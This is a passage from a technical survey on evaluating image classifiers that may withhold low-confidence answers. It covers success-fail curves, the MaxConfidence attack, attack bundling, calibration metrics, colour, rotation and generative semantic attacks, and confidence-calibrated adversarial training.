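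In the 2017 experiments, LeNet-5 classified 34.65% of negative MNIST digits correctly, and the best CIFAR-10 network classified 47.88% of negative CIFAR-10 images correctly. To be calibrated on negatives, these networks would need average confidences of about 0.35 and 0.48. The networks that Hein and colleagues tested had higher average confidence than that on every kind of unfamiliar input. Their lowest averages were 0.463 for MNIST and 0.738 for CIFAR-10. If the 2017 networks were about as confident on negatives, their expected calibration error (ECE) would be at least 0.12 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10.

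This estimate combines results from different networks and pictures, so it gives a reason to expect overconfidence but doesn't measure it. It also applies only to small networks of that period. A large modern network may recognise more negatives or start out underconfident, and either difference would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

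## Scoring a classifier that may withhold its answer

Accuracy treats all wrong labels alike, whether the classifier was hesitant or almost certain. If a system withholds hesitant answers, its testers need a score that separates the two. Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed one in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks against Confidence Thresholding Models*, which they submitted to a machine learning conference in 2018. It consists of two rates, both of which depend on the confidence threshold t:

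- The success rate is the share of unmodified pictures that the classifier labels correctly with confidence of at least t.
- The failure rate is the share of transformed or attacked pictures that it labels wrongly with confidence of at least t.

Withholding an answer on an ordinary image lowers the classifier's success rate just as a wrong answer does, but it doesn't count as a failure when the image is a negative.

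### Two models and a threshold

Suppose a tester tries two models on 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 negatives, with a threshold of 0.9. The numbers are invented:

| Outcome at t = 0.9 | A, ordinary | A, negatives | B, ordinary | B, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer given | 880 | 150 | 800 | 60 |
| Wrong answer given | 10 | 350 | 10 | 20 |
| Answer withheld | 110 | 500 | 190 | 920 |

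If we include the withheld labels that were right, model A labels 300 of the negatives correctly (30%) and model B labels 250 (25%). A is more accurate by this measure, but its failure rate is 35% and B's is 2%, so someone who relied on the answers would get 350 wrong labels from A and 20 from B.

Real networks can differ in the same way. The histograms in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* show that networks trained with the paper's method mislabelled most attacked pictures, but with low confidence. Networks with standard adversarial training made fewer errors, but generally made them with high confidence.

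A model can reduce its failure rate to zero by withholding every answer. For example, a third model could copy all of A's labels but never report a confidence above 0.5. It would have the same accuracy as A and no failures at t = 0.9, but its success rate would be 0%. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about defences that refuse some inputs, and recommend plotting how much each threshold reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

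B's caution lowers its success rate to 80%, against 88% for A. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are. If the penalty is 1 for a withheld answer, 10 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer, A's average penalty is 0.21 per ordinary picture and 4.0 per negative, while B's is 0.29 and 1.12. B's overall average penalty is lower than A's once negatives make up more than about 2.7% of the pictures.

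### Success-fail curves

Comparing two models at the same threshold can be unfair, because one model's 0.9 may mean something quite different from another's. A success-fail curve avoids this by plotting the success rate against the failure rate as t varies. Here are four points from the curves of the two invented models:

| Threshold | A, success | A, failure | B, success | B, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
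| 0 | 92% | 70% | 91% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 62% | 89% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 35% | 80% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 20% | 55% | 0.3% |

At t = 0 the models classify every image, so the success rate is their accuracy on ordinary pictures and the failure rate is their error rate on negatives. As t rises, both rates fall or stay the same.

The two models are best compared at equal success rates. Raising A's threshold to 0.99 lowers its success rate to 80%, the same as B's, but A still fails on 20% of negatives, ten times as often as B. If the application needs a success rate of 91%, however, A is better, failing on 62% of negatives against B's 75%. Neither model performs well at that point, but because the curves cross, no single number can rank the two models for every use.

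The engineer should choose the threshold using only ordinary pictures. Choosing it after looking at the negative images would assume that someone already knew which unfamiliar pictures the system would receive.

*Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) used an early version of these curves, which plotted the share of pictures rejected at each threshold, separately for clean and attacked pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For clean pictures, the paper counted both wrong labels and rejected right answers as errors. Its defence was a group of networks, most of which specialise in some of the classes. This group rejected some clean pictures that a single network classified correctly with high confidence, which the paper describes as an acceptable trade-off for rejecting more of the attacked pictures.

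A rejection rate does not measure whether the accepted answers were right. Two models that each accept 40% of negative images have the same rejection rate, but if one labels all the accepted images correctly and the other labels them all incorrectly, their failure rates are 0% and 40%.

Average confidence is also a poor substitute for the curve, though it can reveal a serious problem. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports averages for networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of norm-bounded attacks. Three of them are:

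| Training | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence, right answers on clean pictures | Average confidence, wrong answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 100.00% | 97.89% |
| Adversarial, one-step search with early stopping | 11.82% | 90.50% | 84.26% |
| Adversarial, many-step search | 40.35% | 56.58% | 75.00% |

The last network is the most accurate under attack, but on average it is more confident when an attack has fooled it than when it correctly labels a clean picture. A confidence threshold high enough to withhold its typical wrong answer would also withhold its typical right answer. The averages don't give the failure rate at any threshold, because that also depends on how widely the confidences are spread.

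Success-fail curves leave out confident errors on ordinary pictures and correct answers on negatives. A model that confidently recognised every negative would have the same failure rate, zero, as one that withheld its answer on all of them. To distinguish such models, a tester should also report the share of negatives that each model answers correctly, which is 15% for A and 6% for B at t = 0.9.

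### The MaxConfidence attack

The failure rate also applies to attacks that search for a damaging picture, and the picture they find can depend on the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues explain that many attacks lower the probability of the right class, while others raise the probability of a chosen wrong class.

Suppose a classifier withholds its answer when its highest probability is below 0.9, and an attacker can turn a photograph of a ship into one of two pictures. For the first, the classifier gives 0.02 to "ship", 0.34 to "truck", 0.33 to "plane" and 0.31 to "car". For the second, it gives 0.05 to "ship" and 0.95 to "truck". An attack that only lowers the probability of "ship" would produce the first picture, and the classifier would withhold its answer. With the second picture, it would wrongly answer "truck". Testing the classifier with such a weak attack therefore makes it look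 safer than it is.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed the MaxConfidence attack for these systems. It has two steps:

1. For each wrong class in turn, search the permitted changes for the picture that gives this class the highest probability.
2. Of the pictures found, keep the one on which the classifier is most confident in a wrong class.

This takes nine searches per picture with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's thousand classes, unless the attacker skips the less promising searches.

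According to the documentation of CleverHans, the attack gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5, provided that the search in the first step is optimal. The reason is that probabilities add up to 1. If a wrong class has a probability above one half, the other classes share less than one half between them, so the wrong class must be the classifier's answer. Write A(x) for the set of pictures that the attacker may make from x, y for the right class and p_k for the probability of class k. The attack computes

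M(x) = max_{k≠y} max_{x′∈A(x)} p_k(x′).

For a threshold t above one half, some permitted picture causes a failure exactly when M(x) is at least t. The picture that reaches M(x) is the attacker's best choice at every such threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender uses.

The argument fails for thresholds below one half. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the attacker again has two pictures to choose from. The classifier assigns the first a probability of 0.45 for "truck" and 0.50 for "ship", and the second 0.40 for "truck" and 0.35 for "ship". An attack that maximizes the truck probability selects the first picture, which the classifier correctly labels a ship. It misses the second, which the classifier would have wrongly labeled a truck.

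The description and the code differ in the same way in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.utils.criteria.classification*, part of a library for testing classifiers. The description counts a picture as a confident error if any wrong class has a probability above the threshold. The code also requires that wrong class to be the classifier's answer. If a classifier gives a picture of a ship 0.55 for "ship" and 0.45 for "truck", and the threshold is 0.4, the picture is a confident error under the description but not under the code. For thresholds above one half, the two agree except when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

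For a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker can find the best permitted change exactly. If the margin is u·x + c and each pixel may change by up to ε, the attacker can lower the margin by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. With a sum of 40 and ε = 0.3, a cat image with a margin of 4 ends up at −8, which the classifier labels "dog" with probability 0.9997. For a network with several layers, the search can get stuck on an image that is better for the attacker than similar images but not the best one permitted, so the measured failure rate may be too low.

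Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences did well on MNIST but not on CIFAR. MNIST is an easy test for defences against norm-bounded attacks because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme undoes most changes of up to 0.3. Rounding would destroy the many middle tones in CIFAR's photographs. It also does not help against a negative digit, because the black pixels have become fully white and rounding leaves them that way.

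### Attack bundling

No attack is best on every picture, so testers usually run several. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objects to the usual practice of listing an error rate for each attack. In his example, a model's error rate is 1% without an attack and 3%, 11% and 99% under three different attacks. A reader might be impressed by the 3% and the 11%, but an attacker would use the third attack.

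Reporting only the highest rate is better but can still be far too low. Take two pictures and two attacks:

| Picture | Error under attack 1 | Error under attack 2 | Error under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so the highest rate is 50%. But an attacker who can try both before choosing will succeed on both pictures. Attack bundling takes the worst result for each picture first and then averages over the pictures. In symbols, let e_a(x) be 1 if attack a causes an error on picture x and 0 if it doesn't. The two ways of combining the results are

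highest single rate = max_a mean_x e_a(x), and bundled rate = mean_x max_a e_a(x).

The bundled rate is never lower than the highest single rate, and can exceed it by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if there are 100 pictures and 100 attacks, and each attack works on only one picture, a different one each time, the highest single rate is 1% and the bundled rate is 100%.

Gaps that large are unlikely in practice. Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks picture by picture, but they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. They say combining attacks also prevents inconclusive comparisons, in which one defence does better against one attack and a second defence does better against another.

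When bundling attacks to measure the failure rate, the tester keeps the wrong answer with the highest confidence for each picture. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who knows the threshold t can also search more efficiently. Once a picture has produced a wrong answer with confidence above t, more work on it can't raise the failure rate, so the attacker should spend the computing time on pictures that haven't yet crossed the threshold.

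He tried this on an MNIST network with some resistance to attacks within an L∞ bound of 0.3. MaxConfidence was stronger with 1,000 search steps than with 40. Combining both versions with random noise was only slightly stronger, and starting each search from several random points added more strength. He argues that a paper defending the network should show only the curve for the strongest bundle, because the weaker curves make the network look safer than it is.

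Some attackers can't try several versions of a picture, because they may have to act too soon or a service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting. An attacker with a private copy of the network can avoid the ban by testing on the copy. If the classifier includes randomness, a picture that worked once may fail the next time, so the attacker has to choose one that works well on average.

Attack software can also be faulty. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that tests of attacks are still often inconsistent and unreliable, partly because of mismatched models and unverified code. Using several attacks together helps when one of them is weak, but not when they all share the same mistake.

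Testers can also bundle negatives with other transformations, counting a failure if the model makes a confident error on any transformed version of a picture. If a model makes confident errors on 35% of negatives and 35% of upside-down pictures, its bundled failure rate can range from 35%, if the same originals cause both kinds of error, to 70%, if no original causes both. Testers can't work out the bundled rate from the two separate rates, so they need to keep the results for each picture.

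### Why negation gives a lower bound

Goodfellow explains that any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, because another attack might fool the classifier on a picture where the first one failed. Negation is an extreme case because each picture has only one negative. Using CleverHans's negation class inside MaxConfidence would gain nothing, since searching for each of the nine wrong classes would return the same negative nine times.

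Let R(x) be all the altered versions of x that people would still assign to its original class. The worst-case failure rate F*(t) is the share of pictures for which at least one member of R(x) causes a confident error. If people recognise the negatives, each negative is one member of R(x), so

failure rate on negatives ≤ F*(t).

Model B's 2% therefore means that F* is at least 2% on the pictures tested, and could be as high as 100%. If people can't recognise some of the negatives, the lower bound doesn't hold until the tester removes them.

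The two-class linear classifier shows that a model can pass on a negative image and still fail on a picture much closer to the original. In the previous section's example with K = 4, the negative of a cat with a margin of 4 had a margin of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 would withhold the answer. But if the absolute weights add up to 40, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.3 can alter the original cat image so that the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9997.

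If the only possible fault is a program inverting the picture by mistake, the tester has no other alterations to search through, and the measured failure rate on negatives is the exact rate for those pictures. Estimating the rate for new pictures still involves sampling error. With 20 confident errors in 1,000 negatives, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

### What AUROC shows

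AUROC depends on which two groups of pictures the tester compares. To measure how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs, testers usually compare ordinary pictures with negatives. A classifier that recognised every picture in both groups with the same high confidence would score 50, no better than guessing, even though its success rate was 100% and its failure rate was zero.

A better choice here is to compare right answers on ordinary pictures with wrong answers on negatives. The success-fail curve contains the same comparison in a different form:

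success rate = (accuracy on ordinary pictures) × (share of those right answers with confidence of at least t)

failure rate = (error rate on negatives) × (share of those wrong answers with confidence of at least t).

AUROC uses only the second factor in each line, so it doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Two models could have the same AUROC even if one mislabels 5% of the negative images and the other mislabels 75%.

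If we join the points in the table of success and failure rates with straight lines, this AUROC is about 81 for model A and 96 for model B. The gap fairly summarizes B's advantage at most thresholds, but it doesn't show that A is better for anyone who needs a success rate of 91%.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Consider two models that both score 95:

- On the first, 5% of the wrong answers on negatives have higher confidence than every right answer on an ordinary picture, and the other 95% have lower confidence than all of them.
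- On the second, every wrong answer on a negative has the same confidence, which is higher than that of 5% of the right answers and lower than that of the rest.

An engineer can set a threshold for the second model that withholds every confident error along with 5% of the right answers, but any threshold that removes the last 5% of the first model's errors also withholds all of its right answers.

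### What calibration error shows

A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary pictures may be poorly calibrated on negatives, so the tester has to calculate its expected calibration error (ECE) on the negatives.

If a model is calibrated on negatives, on average at most 10% of its answers with confidence of 0.9 or more are wrong. Its failure rate at t = 0.9 therefore can't exceed 10%, even if it answers every negative. A's failure rate is 35%, so A is overconfident on negatives.

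B isn't calibrated either, although its 2% failure rate looks compatible with calibration. That rate is low because B answered only 80 negatives. It got 20 of those wrong, or 25%, where calibration would allow at most 10%, so its confidence on the negatives it answers is too high.

This problem barely affects ECE. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, B's gap is at least 0.15, but the bin holds only 8% of the negatives, so it may add as little as 0.012 to the total. A's gap in the same bin is at least 0.6, and the bin holds half the negatives, so it adds at least 0.30.

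A high ECE can also be harmless at a given threshold. A model that labels 25% of the negatives correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.55 has an ECE of 0.30, but no failures at t = 0.9. Conversely, a model that answers every negative with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero but a failure rate of 10%, five times B's. That model would still be far more useful than B, because it would also correctly label 900 of the 1,000 negatives.

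### What risk-coverage curves show

Coverage is the share of pictures that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. On the negatives at t = 0.9, A has a coverage of 50% and a risk of 70%, while B has a coverage of 8% and a risk of 25%. Multiplying coverage by risk gives the failure rate, which is 35% for A and 2% for B.

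Risk is the relevant measure for a person who has received an answer and wants to know whether to trust it. It shows the weakness in B that the failure rate does not show.

A risk-coverage curve drawn only from negatives depends on the order of the confidences, not their level. Suppose a model gives every negative a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99, and all its right answers get higher confidences than its wrong ones. Its curve is as good as its accuracy allows, because a threshold somewhere in that range would separate right from wrong. But with a threshold of 0.9, chosen using ordinary pictures, the model would withhold none of its errors on the negatives.

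Mixing ordinary pictures and negatives in one curve fixes this, because the same threshold then applies to both groups, but the result depends heavily on the mixture. With equal numbers of each, the risk at t = 0.9 is about 26% for A and 3.4% for B. If 1% of the pictures are negatives, the risks are almost the same, at 1.5% for A and 1.3% for B. A tester who knows how often unfamiliar pictures will turn up can use the matching mixture. Otherwise it's safer to keep the groups apart and report coverage and risk on the negatives at a threshold chosen from the ordinary pictures.

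## Colour shifts, rotations and transformations found by search

A picture has only one negative, but a tester can rotate or recolour the picture in many ways and keep trying until the classifier gets one version wrong. This search gets closer to the classifier's worst case, but the result then depends on how many versions the tester tries and how the search chooses them.

### Shifting hue and saturation

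Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack changes the colours of an image because people tend to recognise objects by shape. It uses the HSV system, which describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers.

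The attack works as follows, with a limit of N = 1,000 trials:

1. Convert the picture to HSV.
2. Pick a hue shift at random between 0 and 1, and a saturation shift at random between −i/N and i/N, where i is the number of trials so far.
3. Add the same two shifts to every pixel and leave value alone. Hues that pass 1 start again from 0, and saturations outside the range from 0 to 1 move back to its nearest end.
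4. Show the result to the classifier. Stop if its answer has changed; otherwise go back to step 2.

The first trial shifts only the hue, because the saturation range grows with i, which starts at 0. The range widens slowly because large saturation shifts turn a picture grey or garish.

A hue shift of half a turn is closely related to negation. If M and m are the largest and smallest of a pixel's three colour values, the half turn replaces each value v with M + m − v, while negation replaces it with 1 − v. An orange pixel with red 1, green 0.6 and blue 0 has M + m = 1, so both operations turn it the same blue. A white pixel has M + m = 2, so the hue shift leaves it white, but negation turns it black.

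Hue shifts therefore preserve much of the pattern of light and dark. But they can reverse which of two regions looks lighter, because pure yellow looks much brighter than pure blue even though both have a value of 1.

Hosseini and Poovendran tried the attack on three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
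| Network with norm-bounded adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on randomly shifted colours | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Mądry and colleagues trained the second network to resist small perturbations, but this helped very little against shifted colours. The paper's introduction gives the network's accuracy under attack as 8.6%. Training on shifted colours helped a great deal, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.7 points. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the network trained this way is probably still vulnerable to other kinds of semantic adversarial example.

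The colour-shift study didn't include human labelling of the shifted pictures. Its ten classes rarely depend on colour, so the labels probably still apply, but this would be a poor assumption for a dataset with lemons and oranges. *ColorFool* (2019) raises a different objection, that even small changes of hue and saturation can produce conspicuously unnatural colours. Its attack recolours a picture selectively and preserves the colours of regions, such as people, where viewers would notice a change.

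### What a thousand trials do to the score

VGG16's 5.7% on colour shifts isn't directly comparable with the 47.88% that the best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 scored on negatives. The 2017 network classified one altered version of each picture, while VGG16 had to classify up to 1,000 correctly. The gap therefore doesn't mean that colour shifts are much harder for networks than negation.

Hosseini and Poovendran report that the first trial fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of pictures. Its accuracy after one random hue shift was therefore probably between 80% and 86%, depending on whether the 14% includes pictures it already got wrong. A single hue shift seems to reduce accuracy much less than negation does, although the two were tested on different networks.

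Repeated trials also hide how common the errors are. If only one random shift in 200 makes the classifier err on a picture, the chance of finding such a shift within 1,000 independent trials is over 99%. The final score counts that picture the same as one the classifier gets wrong after every shift.

### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured the effect of extra trials directly. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and moved them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels in CIFAR-10. Their full search tried 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, or 775 versions of each picture. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training:

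| Versions tried | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One at random | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| All 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on rotated and shifted pictures is 61%, 20% or 3%, depending on how it is measured. If every picture had the same chance of causing an error on each try, accuracy after ten tries would have been only about 0.7%. The measured 20.13% shows that the errors are concentrated on some pictures, while the network still classifies others correctly under many rotations.

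A search that used the network's gradients, which show how small changes in angle and position affect its error, was worse at fooling the network than ten random tries. It left the CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy. The error rises and falls many times as a picture turns, so a search that only moves towards higher error gets stuck at a low peak. Gradient searches usually work well for small pixel changes, however.

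Rotation can push part of an object out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added black borders so that no part of the picture was cut off, and retrained the networks on the padded pictures. The full search still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.55%.

Norm-bounded adversarial training gave little protection. Accuracy under the full search was 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and only 1.20% on MNIST, where standard training did much better. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture, then taking a majority vote over several random versions of each test picture, worked better. This raised accuracy under the full search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

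### One recolouring function for the whole picture

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes a broader family of attacks that includes negation and hue shifts. The attacker chooses one function f and applies it to every pixel, rather than changing each pixel separately, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. Negation is the case f(x) = 1 − x.

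Applying the same function f to every pixel's colour doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture, because f could turn every colour into the same grey. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, therefore adds two restrictions. No colour may move far, and similar colours should move in similar directions. In the version that uses red, green and blue values, each value may change by at most 0.1, which is about three times the usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 but still small enough to rule out nearly all negatives.

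ReColorAdv stores f as a grid of sample colours with a new colour for each, and interpolates the rest. It then uses the network's gradients to adjust the new colours over 300 steps. The stronger version measures colour in CIELUV, a system in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. It reduced the accuracy of ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%.

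Converting pictures to grey before classification didn't help, because the attack could still change brightness, and accuracy under attack was 4.1%. With training against ordinary L∞ attacks instead, accuracy was 50.6%. The same kind of training did almost nothing against Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts, which may be because ReColorAdv's changes are closer in size to the ones used in training. However, the experiments used different networks and searches, so they can't confirm this.

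### Editing attributes with a generative model

Rotation and recolouring follow simple formulas, but a generative model (a network trained to produce pictures) can make changes that no simple formula describes, such as adding glasses to a face.

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generative models that redraw a photographed face to match a short list of attribute values, such as age and nose shape. They attacked a network that classified faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. They searched for attribute values that would change the classifier's answer, using gradients passed back through the classifier and the generative model.

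On 500 test pictures, editing glasses alone with a Fader Network reduced accuracy to 52%, and editing nose shape alone reduced it to 14%. Editing three attributes together with the same type of model reduced it to between 1% and 3%. For those combinations, accuracy was still between 81% and 89% after the worst of ten random edits, so the search caused most of the drop. Edits made with a second type of model were less effective, leaving accuracy between 39% and 70%. In one of the two tests of that model, random edits reduced accuracy more than the search did.

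These edits are more likely than rotations to change the correct label. One set included moustaches and eyebrows, which people also use to judge whether a face is male or female. If an edit makes a woman's face look male to most people, the picture isn't a semantic adversarial example.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked face verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. They first made an edited copy of a face, for example with blonde hair, and used a generative model to turn the original and the copy into two sets of internal features. They then blended the two sets, searching for a separate mixing weight for each feature so that the system would match the resulting face to a chosen stranger.

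With separate weights, the attack succeeded in nearly all attempts against one network, compared with 0.08% when it used a single weight on the attribute itself. The pictures also fooled systems that Qiu and colleagues had never queried. Against Face++, a commercial service, they succeeded in 67.69% of attempts at its more lenient setting and 48.21% at its stricter one.

In a user study, 77 participants judged the altered faces reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The study measured how natural the faces looked, not whether participants still recognised the person.

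### Diffusion-based attacks

More recent attacks often use diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the target classifier's gradients at each step to steer the picture towards a chosen wrong label, while the diffusion model keeps it looking like a photograph.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, write this balance as a product of two probability distributions:

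p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′).

The first factor, p_vic, is high for pictures to which the classifier gives the chosen wrong label. The second, p_dis, is high for pictures that resemble the original. If resemblance means a small squared L2 distance, p_dis is a bell curve centred on the original picture. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model, so that a picture can differ greatly from the original in pixel values and still count as similar. For photographs, they adapt a diffusion model to the original picture. For MNIST, they train another type of generative model on shifted, rotated and distorted copies of the original digit.

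The MNIST experiment is one of the few in which people checked the labels. All 1,800 altered digits fooled an adversarially trained network, compared with 25.3% for a standard norm-bounded attack. The rate was 100% partly because the method discards candidates that fail. Five people assigned 92.6% of the digits to their original class, so about 7% fooled the network but were not semantic adversarial examples. Only 24.3% also fooled a different, ordinarily trained network.

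Other research aims to make such attacks stronger or easier to carry out. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) trains for natural appearance and attack strength in separate stages, because the two goals conflict. *IDATA* (2026) is a transfer attack, which needs only a substitute network, not the target itself. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) is also designed for attackers without access to the target's internals.

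### Comparing the families

| Transformation | Evidence that the label survives | Largest change to a pixel value | Access to the classifier | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Good for road signs, weak for some other classes | 1 | None | Errors |
| Hue and saturation shifts | Plausible for CIFAR-10, no human test | 1 | Its answers | Errors |
| Rotation and translation | Plausible for small angles | 1 at sharp edges | Its answers | Errors |
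| ReColorAdv | Strong, because colours barely move | 0.1 in the RGB version | Gradients | Errors |
| Attribute edits | Depends on the attribute and the class | No fixed limit | Gradients of the target or a substitute | Errors, or matches beyond a threshold |
| Diffusion and related models | 92.6% in one MNIST test | Usually no fixed limit | Gradients, a substitute or outputs | Mostly errors |

Much of the research on human perception measures whether people notice the change rather than whether the original label still applies. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) require that an unrestricted adversarial example meet the conditions for a semantic one and that people rate it as hardly more modified than an ordinary picture. With 346 participants, they found that three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks all failed this second condition.

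A negative would almost certainly fail it too, since anyone can see that the picture has been altered. This matters to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but the negative of a ship is a fair test of confidence because it still shows a ship.

None of the main results in this section is a failure rate, and the search methods make one hard to estimate. Hosseini and Poovendran's search and the one by Joshi and colleagues both stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes. With two classes, as in the face experiment, this happens when the confidence of the wrong class passes 0.5. ReColorAdv's objective stops improving once the most probable wrong class ties with the right class, and neither of two tied classes can have a probability above 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.9 might therefore withhold many of the errors behind the low accuracies. However, the same transformations might produce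 confident errors if the searches were designed to find them.

SemanticAdv comes closest to measuring confidence, because a face counts as a match only if its distance from the target's face is below the system's threshold. For hue shifts and rotations, the tester could combine the results for all the versions tried, which would require the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

A search for colour shifts, rotations or other transformations produces different pictures for each classifier, so people have to label each set separately. Negation has no settings to search over, so every classifier can be tested on the same negatives, which people need to label only once.

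Negation has no worst case to search for, so a classifier could do well on negatives and still have a weakness like the one that Engstrom and colleagues' full search exposed. A useful compromise would be a fixed list of transformations, such as the negative, eleven evenly spaced hue shifts and a small grid of rotations. Every classifier would still receive the same pictures, and the tester could report the combined failure rate as well as the rate for each transformation.

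## Methods meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does little to control a network's confidence on unfamiliar pictures. Researchers have tried to lower it by changing the training, checking each new picture against the training data, and adding a separate detector. None of the results below comes from plain negative images, so we can only infer how each method would treat them from how it works and from its results on other unfamiliar inputs.

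### Training confidence to fade

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label everywhere within the norm bound. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele instead trained a network to be certain about the original picture and less certain as an attack moves away from it. At the edge of the bound, the network should give every class the same probability.

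For a picture with label y and K classes, the target is

λ · onehot(y) + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

Here onehot(y) gives probability 1 to the right class and 0 to the others, δ is the change to the picture, ε is the bound, and ρ sets how quickly the target fades. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value used in the main experiments, the target is:

| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the right class |
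|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 |

The fade is very steep. On CIFAR-10, where ε was 0.03, a change of one step on the scale from 0 to 255 lowers the target to about 0.32. The fading target applies only to changes that the training program finds by searching for the highest probability of any wrong class, much as the MaxConfidence attack does. Applying it to every small change would make no sense, since ordinary camera noise is larger than one step. Pictures altered by the search make up half of each training batch, and the other half are ordinary pictures with their full labels.

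The fading target also removes a conflict in standard adversarial training. Suppose there are only two training points, with different labels, exactly ε apart. Standard adversarial training teaches the classifier to predict each label at both points, so the best it can do is give both points the more common label. With the fading target, when an attack on one point reaches the other, the target there is only an even split between the labels, and the best classifier labels both points correctly. This may be why the method reduces accuracy less. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the error was 10.1% with fading, 16.6% with comparable adversarial training and 8.3% with ordinary training.

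### Results on attacks not seen in training

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold using ordinary pictures only, so that the network still answered at least 99% of those it classified correctly. They then measured a thresholded robust error:

(pictures with a permitted version answered wrongly above the threshold) / (pictures with any permitted version answered above the threshold).

The original picture counts as a permitted version, so the denominator includes nearly every picture and the result is close to a failure rate. If only negatives counted, the same formula would give the risk instead.

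The table gives the percentage thresholded robust error for standard adversarial training and for the fading target. The networks were trained only on L∞ attacks. L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and L0 is the number of changed pixels. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, fading | SVHN, standard | SVHN, fading | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, fading |
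|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, as in training | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, larger bound | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Any change to the border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

Fading did better than standard adversarial training on every unseen attack, though on CIFAR-10 it barely helped when the L∞ bound doubled. When an attacker could pick the most damaging unseen attack for each picture, the error with fading was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. With standard training of this kind, it was at least 99% on all three.

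These figures depend heavily on the search. On SVHN, one attack on the fading network produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. Combining all the attacks raised the error to 39.1%, and a better search might raise it further.

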